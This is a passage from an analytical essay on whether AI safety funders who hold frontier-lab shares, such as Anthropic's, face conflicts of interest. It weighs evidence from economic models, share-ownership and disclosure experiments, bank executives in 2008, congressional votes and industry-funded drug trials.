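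Insurance for an AI catastrophe may not exist, though. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors one may be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses. These pass more of the harm back to shareholders, but only up to what the company is worth.

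Lawmakers could also let victims collect from shareholders directly. That would probably make shareholders more careful, but a foundation with $5 billion in Anthropic shares would itself be at risk, so it would have a strong financial reason to oppose the law. Safety regulation avoids this difficulty, although Shavell notes that its effectiveness is limited by how well the regulator knows which precautions to require.

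Much of the harm from AI may never lead to a successful claim. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that Anthropic describes dangers such as job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to itself. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks and wants the company to publish a second document about how AI could harm everyone else. One entry concerns a Kenyan worker with the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. Such harm barely affects a lab's share price unless it leads to a lawsuit, a boycott or a new law.

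### Safety as a way to protect long-run value

Safety can also help a lab's business in the long run. Customers want models that behave well, and lawmakers who trust the labs may regulate them less. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a severe incident could lead to legal claims, regulatory costs and damage to customers' trust. A patient shareholder might therefore accept lower profits now to protect larger ones later.

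This works best for dangers that customers can see. They notice when a model deletes a database, but they can't tell whether a lab's research has raised the chance of extinction from 10 to 10.1 percent. Customers also don't always reward caution. Anthropic warned investors that delaying a model for more testing could weaken its competitive position and customer relationships. It also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

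Competition weakens the long-run argument further. Suppose Anthropic could delay a model at a cost of 5 percent of its value, but this would lower the chance of extinction only from 10 to 9.5 percent because rivals would carry on. Its shareholders would gain about half a percent from the lower risk and lose 5 percent to competitors. If the owners of every lab faced the same choice and considered only the money, none would want their own lab to delay. Fear of extinction would give them a reason to want an agreement that all labs delay, but only if it cost them little enough.

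Anthropic's prospectus fits this picture fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic thinks any slowdown must be industry-wide. In his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also thinks it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic also admits its models' abilities may grow faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

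Shareholders who plan to sell soon have less reason to care about the long run. For example, a measure might cost 2 percent of a lab's value and remove a 1 percent yearly risk of ruin for five years. Someone who keeps the shares for all five years gains about 5 percent from the lower risk, or 3 percent after paying for the measure. Someone who sells after six months avoids only half a percent of risk. If buyers can see the cost in the accounts but not the danger, that seller loses about 1.5 percent.

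If buyers could see the danger, they would pay more for a safer lab, and even a shareholder who was about to sell would want the safety measure. How much short-term and long-term owners differ in wanting it therefore depends on how much outsiders know. Publishing test results and letting in independent evaluators could narrow the gap. This matters for Anthropic because many shareholders, including employees and charities that want cash for grants, may sell when their lockups end in 2027.

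Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. In June, Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to find out whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. But even if they did, a funder's shares would still lose value when a pause cut profits, so the company's caution wouldn't change the funder's financial incentives.

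### How much risk is extra money worth?

People value their lives for reasons other than money, and a billionaire gains less from another dollar than a poor person does. The analysis so far has left out both facts. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents an economic model of how much extinction risk is worth accepting in return for higher living standards.

In the simplest version, AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g of 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a chance δ of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI and, if humanity survives, keeps the resulting standard of living from then on. Society should continue until v = g/δ, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life for the average American at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is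 10, so using AI is worthwhile until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk δ is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, which is already below 6, so AI isn't worth using for either value of γ. Jones made up these yearly risks to illustrate the model.

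He also considered a one-time gamble in which all the risk of extinction comes at the start. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting for three possible rewards. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year, and 1 percent of people would die each year.

| How fast extra money loses its value | 10% yearly growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
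| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When relative risk aversion (γ) is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, but longer lives justify a much larger one. A shareholder who opposes a pause may therefore care more about cures for cancer than about the share price. People without shares can oppose a pause for the same reason, so a shareholder's opposition isn't good evidence that they are protecting an investment.

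Many AI safety funders give great weight to future generations, which can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, Jones found that discounting the future less reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too.

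The earlier calculations counted only money, which amounts to setting v at 1 in the model. Jones's formulas imply that an average American should give up about 6 percent of their consumption to cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 percent. A rich shareholder who consumes 100 times as much should give up about 11 percent if γ is 1, but nearly 90 percent if γ is 2.

A co-founder with $20 billion could lose half of it in a pause and live much as before, so even a small improvement in the chance of survival would be worth far more to them than the money. This is a better argument for trusting wealthy owners than the claim that extinction would ruin their shares, but it depends on their wealth and applies equally to someone with $20 billion in cash. It also leaves out status and power, which a co-founder might lose along with the company's lead. And the prospect of large personal losses doesn't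 always deter people from taking risks. Some bank executives held on to their own banks' stock until the 2008 crash.

### Shares promised to charity

A donor who has pledged shares doesn't plan to spend the money on themselves, so it matters much less that each extra dollar of personal spending is worth less than the last. If the tenth billion dollars of donations does about as much good as the first, more money never stops being useful to the donor. The donor may therefore be reluctant to give up a billion dollars' worth of malaria treatment for safety, even if they would happily give up personal luxuries for it.

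But donors who want to save lives should also count the lives that a safety measure would save. Suppose donations save one life per $10,000. The $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have promised would then save about 11 million people. In a world of 8 billion, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million people on average. So the co-founders would save more lives by supporting such a measure, even if it made all their pledged shares worthless. The same would be true if it cut the risk by only 0.15 percentage points.

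The same reasoning applies to the foundation that was asked for $10 million to campaign for a pause. The $25 million it would expect to lose on its shares could have saved 2,500 lives. If the pause would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 percent, a campaign that made the pause one percentage point more likely would save 800,000 lives on average. The loss on the shares is no reason to turn down a campaign this effective.

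The loss on the shares could still be a reason to fund something else first. Counting that loss, the campaign costs $35 million and saves about 23,000 lives per million dollars. A $10 million research grant that saved 300,000 lives and didn't affect the share price would save 30,000 per million, so the foundation would rank the research first. If it held cash instead of shares, it would rank the campaign first, because the campaign would cost only $10 million and save 80,000 lives per million. Owning shares could therefore shift even an entirely unselfish funder from one kind of safety work to another.

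The calculation becomes harder when the donations would fund AI safety, because a fall in the share price then means less safety work later. If a pause would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point but wipe out $2.5 billion of pledged shares, the donor's choice depends on how much the lost research would have achieved. If every $1 billion of research would lower the chance by half a point, the lost money would have lowered it by 1.25 points, and the donor should oppose the pause. If $1 billion would lower it by only a tenth of a point, the lost money would have lowered it by a quarter of a point, and the donor should support the pause. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so a donor who would rather keep the shares can easily believe the more convenient one.

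## Experiments on how ownership changes judgement

People who would rather keep their shares have a motive to believe that a pause would do little good, but that doesn't prove their beliefs have changed. To test for a change without a selection effect, researchers assign stakes by lottery and later compare the winners with the losers. If the groups are large, they start out much alike in income, politics and temperament, so a later difference too big to be luck must come from winning the stake.

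The ideal experiment would give some AI safety funders $1 billion in Anthropic shares and others $1 billion in cash, and then compare their grants. Researchers have instead given ordinary people stakes worth about $100 at most, for up to seven weeks, and let them keep what they earned. The participants weren't donors planning to give the money away, and none of the experiments concerned AI. The results are therefore better evidence of which way a stake can push someone's judgement than of how far it would push a foundation with billions of dollars in shares.

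### How owners read news about what they own

*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2019) used a small artificial stock market to test whether owners and non-owners draw different conclusions from the same news. Online participants each spent 2,000 points on three of six goods. All six had the same price and nothing distinguished them, so the choice was in effect random. Over 15 rounds, the price of each good repeatedly rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising, and participants estimated that chance for all six goods in every round. They earned money if their own goods did well, and could earn another dollar for an accurate estimate.

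The right estimate depends only on the number of times the price has risen, u, and fallen, d. Someone who starts out thinking that every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely should estimate (1 + u)/(2 + u + d). After ten rises and five falls, that is 11/17, or about 65 percent, whether or not they own the good.

Owners reacted more strongly than non-owners to both gains and losses. When a good had gained more than 20 percent, its owners put its chance of rising 5.2 percentage points higher than non-owners did. When a good had lost value, its owners put the chance 1.9 points lower. People's estimates for goods they didn't own were close to correct. These figures come from the 410 of 598 participants whose answers showed they understood the task. Including everyone gave a similar but less clear pattern.

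The cause seems to be attention. When the researchers asked another group only about goods they didn't own, which focused their attention on those goods, that group overreacted in the same way. *Three Essays on Financial Decision-Making* (Hirshman, 2020) reports that the result was also the same when the researchers handed out the goods at random. In a separate experiment, Hirshman again found that owners reacted more strongly to recent news than non-owners did, although participants overall reacted too little. Owners may therefore react more than other people without always overreacting.

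The effect also changed what people would pay. In a second experiment, Hartzmark and colleagues showed participants real Amazon customer ratings for power banks, the portable batteries that recharge phones. Without any ratings, owners wanted $34.47 on average to sell a power bank, while non-owners would pay $28.93. Ratings of around five stars roughly doubled this gap, and bad ratings closed it.

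Neither experiment followed participants afterwards to see whether the effect lasted. In a large US consumer survey, people who owned shares extrapolated from the stock market's recent returns about twice as much as people who didn't, which is some evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory. But the owners had chosen to invest, so a selection effect could explain part of the difference.

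These results are evidence against simple wishful thinking, since wishful owners would have stayed optimistic after bad news. For a funder who owns shares in a lab, the direction of the bias would depend on the news. Anthropic's shares have risen about fifteenfold since March 2025, which could lead their owners to overrate the company. A serious accident could make the same people too critical of it. However, participants judged only prices and products, and someone can overestimate a company's prospects without overestimating the safety of its models.

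### Israelis who received shares before an election

An experiment in Israel comes closer to the choices that safety funders face, because it measured how shares affected people's views on a shared danger. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis about six weeks before the March 2015 election. They randomly chose 1,036 of them to receive shares worth about $50 or $100, or vouchers for buying shares. The other 309 were the control group. Most of the shares were in Israeli or Palestinian banks, telephone companies and stock indexes. Each week, owners could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision.

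The main dispute in Israeli politics was over peace talks with the Palestinians. The left wanted to restart them, while the right thought concessions would be too dangerous. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys so that participants wouldn't guess the purpose of the shares. This seems to have worked, since only one owner mentioned the election when asked what researchers could learn from the study.

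| Vote in March 2015 | Control group | Offered shares or vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Centre, other or no vote | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Right | 35.8% | 31.2% |

The two groups had voted almost identically in 2013. The evidence that the left gained is stronger than the evidence that the right lost. If the shares had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed gap in support for the left about once in 90 experiments, and one as large as the observed gap for the right about once in 15. About a fifth of the people offered a stake never took it up. Jha and Shayo estimate that support for the left rose by 7.3 percentage points among those who did.

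A year after the experiment, Jha and Shayo surveyed 943 of the participants again. Those who had been offered shares were still 4.9 points more likely to favour the left and 3.1 points less likely to favour the right.

In this case, a financial stake moved people toward a policy intended to reduce a risk that the whole country shared. Jha and Shayo cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that a two-state solution would bring Israelis $123 billion over ten years, while a return to widespread violence would cost Israel $250 billion. Voters on the right would object that concessions increase the danger, but the experiment is still good evidence that owning shares need not make people favour the option they see as more reckless. Support for concessions rose mainly among risk-averse people, which suggests that owners had become more worried about leaving the conflict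 unresolved.

Jha and Shayo found little sign that people voted to make their shares more valuable, even though moves toward peace tend to raise share prices in Israel. They had closed out the holdings of about a third of the owners on the weekend before the election, and these people shifted at least as much as those who still held shares. People offered $100 also didn't shift significantly more than people offered $50. This makes it unlikely, too, that the extra money changed their votes, which matters because the control group didn't receive an equal sum in cash.

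Owners seem instead to have changed their minds about the policy. They became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem, and they read more financial news. Owners new to investing became more likely to expect peace to help Israel's economy, but no more likely to expect it to help their own finances. Jha and Shayo call their analysis of the causes exploratory because it divides participants into smaller groups.

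If this explanation is right, owning shares could keep influencing a funder's views after it sells them. A foundation that sold its Anthropic shares tomorrow would no longer lose money in a pause, but its staff might have spent years following the company's fortunes and thinking about AI as investors. The resulting bias would fade slowly, if at all.

We can infer little about large holdings from the lack of an incentive effect, and Jha and Shayo think a larger experiment could well produce one. A voter with $50 in shares had almost nothing to gain from peace through the share price, whereas a foundation with most of its money in one lab has a great deal to lose from a pause.

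Peace in Israel promised to reduce a shared danger and raise share prices, so paying attention to the stock market could make the case for peace clearer. A pause in AI, however, would lower a lab's share price, so the Israeli result is more encouraging for measures that protect a lab's value by preventing accidents than for a pause.

### Investing and support for regulation

Shares can also make people more sceptical of regulation. In *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*, Margalit and Shayo (2017) ran a similar experiment with about 2,700 adults in England, around 60 percent of whom had never invested in the stock market. They gave 1,560 participants £50 each to invest over six weeks and kept 520 as a control group. Most of the rest presumably invested pretend money. Some participants traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, while others traded assets whose value depended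 on the results of American baseball teams. As in Israel, the political questions came in a survey that appeared unrelated to the investments.

In VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the two researchers report that investing moved people to the right on economic fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success. The shift equalled 9 to 12 percent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and 11 to 14 percent among people who traded real shares with real money. It largely persisted a year later.

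Investors also moved to the right on taxes and market regulation, but not on unemployment assistance. The clearest change was on pensions. Those who traded real shares with real money were 7.5 percentage points more likely than the control group to support letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market, an increase of nearly a third.

Investment performance made little difference, which suggests that people weren't simply defending their profits. Margalit and Shayo think that trading made people more familiar with financial markets and more trusting of them. The baseball assets had a smaller effect that could have been chance, and pretend money had no detectable effect. These results fit their explanation, but because the baseball effect is uncertain, they don't prove that baseball assets affect people less than shares do.

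This result suggests that owning shares may reduce support for AI safety measures that involve more regulation of companies, such as testing rules and liability. The evidence is only indirect, because someone can want lower taxes on shares and still want strict rules for a technology that might kill everyone. The Israeli experiment found no significant change in views on economic policy, so the effect may depend on the country or on which questions researchers ask.

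The English result applies to shares in general, not just one company's, so a funder who swapped Anthropic shares for an index fund might still be influenced. However, someone who leaves an index fund alone gets much less practice at trading than the participants did. The influence is probably weakest for people who have owned shares for decades. Moskovitz was a rich shareholder long before Anthropic existed, so one more investment is unlikely to have changed his view of markets. Anthropic employees who have just acquired their first large holding are more like the beginners in the experiment.

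A study of property in Argentina suggests that the effect isn't limited to small, temporary stakes. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, studied squatters on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. In this natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control gave some squatters legal title to their land, for reasons unrelated to their own characteristics. Squatters with titles held beliefs more favourable to free markets than their neighbours without them. Land matters far more to a family than £50 in shares, but owning a home also differs in many ways from owning part of a company.

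### Judging a company while working for one side

People who help a foundation choose grants may own no lab shares themselves, but they still work for someone who does. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied how working for an interested party affects judgement. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

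Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. Both groups had unusual reasons to be careful, because the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. The auditors also tended to propose more favourable accounting of their own when they worked for the company, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance. Moore and colleagues tested them only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would last.

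A second experiment tested whether people could set such a bias aside. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four, made up of the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers first gave their opinions publicly. They then told the experimenter privately what they thought the company was worth, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The private figure couldn't affect the sale, so the advisers had no financial reason to distort it.

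The advisers' roles still biased their private judgements. Moore and colleagues concluded that the advisers believed the biased opinions they had given in public. A grantmaker who sincerely tries to be impartial may therefore still be biased.

That would not necessarily be an effect of owning shares. Moore and colleagues attribute the bias to people's affiliation with an interested party, and some of the advisers earned $9 whatever the company's price. Loyalty to an employer might be enough to bias judgement, and so might a funder's personal ties to a lab.

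People can also be biased when they judge rules about their own conflicts of interest. Carnegie Mellon University describes research that found this bias among physicians and financial planners who assessed conflict-of-interest policies for their own fields. The researchers got the idea from doctors' objections to a hospital's new policy, and wondered how the same objections would sound about another profession. A foundation that decides for itself whether its lab shares are a problem is in much the same position as those doctors.

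### Whether disclosure helps

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Disclosure is the usual response to such conflicts and is meant to let other people allow for possible bias. In the experiment, advisers helped other participants estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were higher, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this. Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough.

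Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains why both sides respond badly to disclosure. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Recipients don't know how much to discount the advice, partly because they think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption and overlook unintentional bias.

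People have trouble ignoring a number even when they know it is useless. Cain describes an experiment in which participants added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses.

A foundation could run into the same difficulty if it published a favourable assessment of Anthropic and disclosed that it owned Anthropic shares. Readers would know to be cautious, but not whether the assessment was slightly too kind, badly wrong or fair. The foundation's staff might also check their reasoning less carefully because they had already warned readers.

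Disclosure could create a separate problem for the groups a foundation supports. Cain argues that people often feel pressure to serve someone else's interests once everybody knows what those interests are. A research group that learns its main funder has billions of dollars in Anthropic shares might hesitate to publish a damaging study of the company, even if the funder would welcome it. Secrecy would prevent that pressure, but it isn't a good remedy either, because outsiders would have no reason to look for bias.

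Later research has given mixed results. In further experiments, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, again found that disclosure can lead to more biased advice, because advisers exaggerate strategically and because they feel the warning gives them permission. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

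Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed the disagreement over disclosure in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. Some experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can limit the harm from disclosure. But Cain and Banker argue that many favourable results come from unrealistic situations, in which disclosure makes it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. An honest grantmaker's unconscious bias would be harder to detect.

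Feedback and reputation also work best when people can eventually check the advice, as they can by counting the coins in a jar. But if a foundation with lab shares turns down a campaign for a pause, nobody may ever learn whether the campaign would have succeeded or whether the pause would have prevented a catastrophe. A biased decision could therefore look as reasonable years later as it did when the foundation made it.

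## How people with a financial stake behaved in other industries

Experiments can isolate the effect of owning shares, but researchers can only afford to hand out small stakes. To see how people act with millions of dollars at risk, we have to look at people who already owned shares worth that much, such as bankers before the 2008 crash. They didn't receive their shares at random, so selection effects are a problem throughout.

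### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Many American banks entered the financial crisis with chief executives who held large amounts of their own bank's stock. If owning stock leads people to avoid ruin, these banks should have come through the crisis better than banks whose chief executives owned less.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested whether chief executives' financial stakes in 98 banks were related to how the banks' shares performed during the crisis. They valued each executive's shares and options at the end of 2006 and calculated how many dollars the executive would gain if the share price rose by 1 percent. They compared that gain with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences such as the bank's size and its share performance in 2006. The median chief executive's stake was worth $35.6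 million, about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had more than $1 billion at stake, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $912 million.

Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse. One standard deviation more at stake, or roughly 4.7 times as many dollars, went with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found lower returns at banks where the chief executive owned a larger percentage of the bank, but that weaker link could have been chance. So there is some evidence that ownership made things worse and none that it protected the banks. Cash bonuses and stock options, which many critics blamed for the crisis, had no clear link to a bank's performance after allowing for other differences.

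More than three-quarters of the bank chief executives reported selling none of their shares in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them hedging against a fall in the price. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median lost $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that these executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and didn't expect them to turn out so badly.

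The study's main weakness is that a bank's past strategy helped determine how much its chief executive had at stake. If a bank grew fast by making risky loans, its share price would have soared, making its chief executive richer on paper before the loans went bad. Controlling for share performance in 2006 removes only part of this problem.

Ownership might itself have made banks less careful. Banks borrow most of the money they lend, and when one fails, limited liability leaves much of the loss with its lenders or the government. A chief executive who thinks like a shareholder may therefore accept risks that are bad for everyone else. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite earlier research suggesting that tying bankers' pay more closely to the share price could make the whole financial system riskier.

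### Executives who sold along the way

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) disputes the assumption that the collapse of Bear Stearns and Lehman, the two most famous failures, wiped out their leaders' wealth. Commentators had concluded from that assumption that these people could have had no incentive to gamble. Cayne and Fuld did each lose more than $900 million, measured from the peak share price in early 2007, but regulatory filings show that the top five executives at each bank had been taking out money for years.

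| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Sales of shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total taken out or left | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

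Shareholders who kept their shares throughout the same period lost most of their money. Cayne came out only about $28 million ahead because he kept twice as many shares as he sold, while Fuld came out about $222 million ahead.

Both banks made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. This did little to restrain long-serving executives, since an older batch of shares became free to sell every year. Lehman also granted stock options that executives could often use within a year.

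Selling even a modest fraction of their shares can change whether a gamble is worthwhile for an executive. Suppose an executive has $100 million in shares, and a new strategy would immediately raise the price by half but create a 40 percent chance that the shares later become worthless. An executive who has to keep every share would have an expected $90 million (60 percent of $150 million) and should turn the strategy down. An executive who sells one-sixth of the shares at the higher price would break even on average, and one who sells half would have an expected $120 million.

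The two studies disagree less than Bhagat and Bolton (2011) suggest by presenting them as rival explanations of the crisis. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold everything they could in 2007. They claim that the pay arrangements gave executives a reason to take too much risk, but say they haven't shown that anyone acted on it. They also studied only two banks, both of which failed. Executives at banks that survived may have sold just as many shares.

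Together, the studies are evidence against relying on owners to prevent a disaster. The executives who kept their shares had a strong reason to look for danger and still missed it. Others had less reason to look because they were free to sell. A rule against selling could fix the second problem if it covered old shares as well as new ones, but it would not help when an owner sincerely misjudged the danger.

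### Members of Congress who voted on their own shares

In one respect, AI safety funders are more like lawmakers than bank executives, who ran the companies they owned shares in. Funders mostly influence labs from outside, by paying for research and campaigns. Similarly, a member of Congress can own shares in a company and then vote on the rules it must follow.

Tahoun and van Lent (2019), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, studied the votes on the $700 billion bank rescue of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the first version on 29 September and passed another on 3 October. The study used members' financial disclosures to identify who owned shares in financial institutions, and about 30 percent did. It controlled for party, ideology, campaign donations and opinion in each member's district.

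| Chance of voting for the rescue | Owned financial shares | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | 67% | 41% |
| Second vote | 73% | 54% |

The obvious objection is that the causation might run the other way. Someone who thinks banks are vital to the economy may buy bank shares and also vote to save banks. Owners may also have understood the crisis better because they were watching their own shares fall. Tahoun and van Lent tried several ways of separating these explanations from self-interest:

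- They looked at 56 members who had owned financial shares at some point between 2004 and 2007 but no longer did at the start of 2008. These members had presumably believed in banks too, but having once owned the shares had no clear link to how they voted.
- They matched owners with non-owners from the same party who had received similar donations from banks and faced similar opposition from voters. Owners were still 11.6 percentage points more likely to support the first bill.
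- They checked seven votes from 2007 on other subjects, including a trade agreement, and found no consistent link with owning financial shares.
- They examined 84 members whose spouses had pension plans invested in the markets. Members were about 23 percent more likely to support the first bill if the spouse's plan lost money in 2008.

None of these tests is decisive. The former owners may have sold because they had lost faith in banks. A couple can learn about a crisis from a bad pension statement, as well as gain a reason to want it over. The pension figures also cover all of 2008, including the months after the votes. Tahoun and van Lent acknowledge that only randomly assigned shares could settle the question. Still, the results for former owners are evidence that the money itself mattered. They also differ from the Israeli experiment, where people whose holdings had been closed out shifted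 at least as much as those who still had them. One possible reason is that the members of Congress had far more than $100 at risk.

Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests of Public Officials*, looked at a wider set of votes, five in the House between 1999 and 2008. They recorded more than 100,000 assets from members' disclosure forms. For each vote, they estimated how much more likely a member was to vote yes if an unusually large part of their stock portfolio was in the companies that stood to gain.

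| Vote | Companies that stood to gain | Increase in chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Letting banks merge with insurers, 1999 | Citicorp and Travelers | 1.1 points |
| Deregulating derivatives, 2000 | Five large banks | No clear link |
| Bank rescue, first vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 points |
| Bank rescue, second vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 points |
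| Rescue of carmakers, 2008 | General Motors and Ford | 8 points |

Only the result for carmakers is statistically strong. In the other three positive results, the estimate is less than twice its standard error, so chance could fairly plausibly explain them. The effects on the bank rescue are also much smaller than Tahoun and van Lent's, probably in part because Peterson and Grose counted only shares in firms that had already got into trouble. They call their findings associations and don't claim causation. They also cite a 1983 study by Welch and Peters that found no direct effect of farm holdings on votes about agriculture.

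What I find most useful here is the direction of the votes.

Owners of the affected shares leaned toward less government control of banking in 1999 and toward a huge government intervention in 2008, in both cases favouring whatever would help their shares. If funders with lab equity behave the same way, they will lean toward a testing rule that favours their lab and away from a pause, rather than oppose regulation in general.

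The Campaign Legal Center's *Congressional Stock Trading by the Numbers* (2025) reports that 48 percent of members of Congress disclosed owning stock in their 2025 filings, and that only seven had a qualified blind trust, in which an independent manager makes the investment decisions. The public argument is mostly about whether members trade on inside knowledge, and the evidence is mixed. *Capital in the Capitol* covers trades from 2012 to 2023 and finds that members' portfolios on average matched the market or did worse, while Ma (2025) reports on a working paper in which congressional leaders beat ordinary members by up to 47 percent a year.

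But a member can vote to protect shares without ever trading them. Peterson and Grose point out that the 2012 law against insider trading in Congress doesn't forbid this. They suggest that lawmakers might consider barring members from voting on bills that affect companies in which they own a lot of stock, but warn that banning ownership could deter good candidates. Fortune (2026) reports that the Campaign Legal Center opposed a stock-trading ban the House took up in July 2026, partly because it would still let members profit from their official position.

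### Drug companies that paid for research

Safety funders also pay for research on the labs, and medicine has the best evidence on what happens when an interested party funds research. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed that evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared studies funded by the maker of a drug or device with studies funded in other ways.

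Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. If half of the other studies were favourable, for example, about 64 percent of the manufacturers' studies would be. The conclusions of industry-funded studies were also 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results, though only six papers examined this. If conclusions and results agreed in 90 percent of other studies, they would agree in about 75 percent of the industry-funded ones.

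Companies may choose to test products they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. This could account for much of the first finding, but it doesn't easily explain why the conclusions fit the results less well. The review also has more evidence on how often sponsored studies were favourable than on how much they exaggerated. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 papers had data on the size of the effects, but that the reviewers couldn't combine them.

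Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks on a study's quality don't explain the difference. A sponsor can influence research in ways that those checks may miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several, including how researchers frame the question, which results they report and how they describe them. A funder with Anthropic shares might, for instance, pay for a careful, accurate study of how often models delete files by mistake but never pay for one on whether models deceive their evaluators.

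Drug companies are an imperfect comparison for foundations because they often design the trials themselves, whereas a foundation usually gives a grant and leaves the design to the researchers. A foundation is more likely to influence research by choosing whom and what to fund. That influence is harder for readers to detect, because they can check whether a study's conclusions follow from its results but can't read studies that were never funded.

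### The Gates Foundation's investments

In January 2007, the Los Angeles Times published *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007), an investigation of the companies in which the foundation had invested its endowment. It begins with a 14-month-old boy in Ebocha, Nigeria. He had been vaccinated against polio and measles in a campaign the foundation supported, but he had had trouble breathing for almost his whole life. People in the town blamed fumes from the flares at a nearby oil plant.

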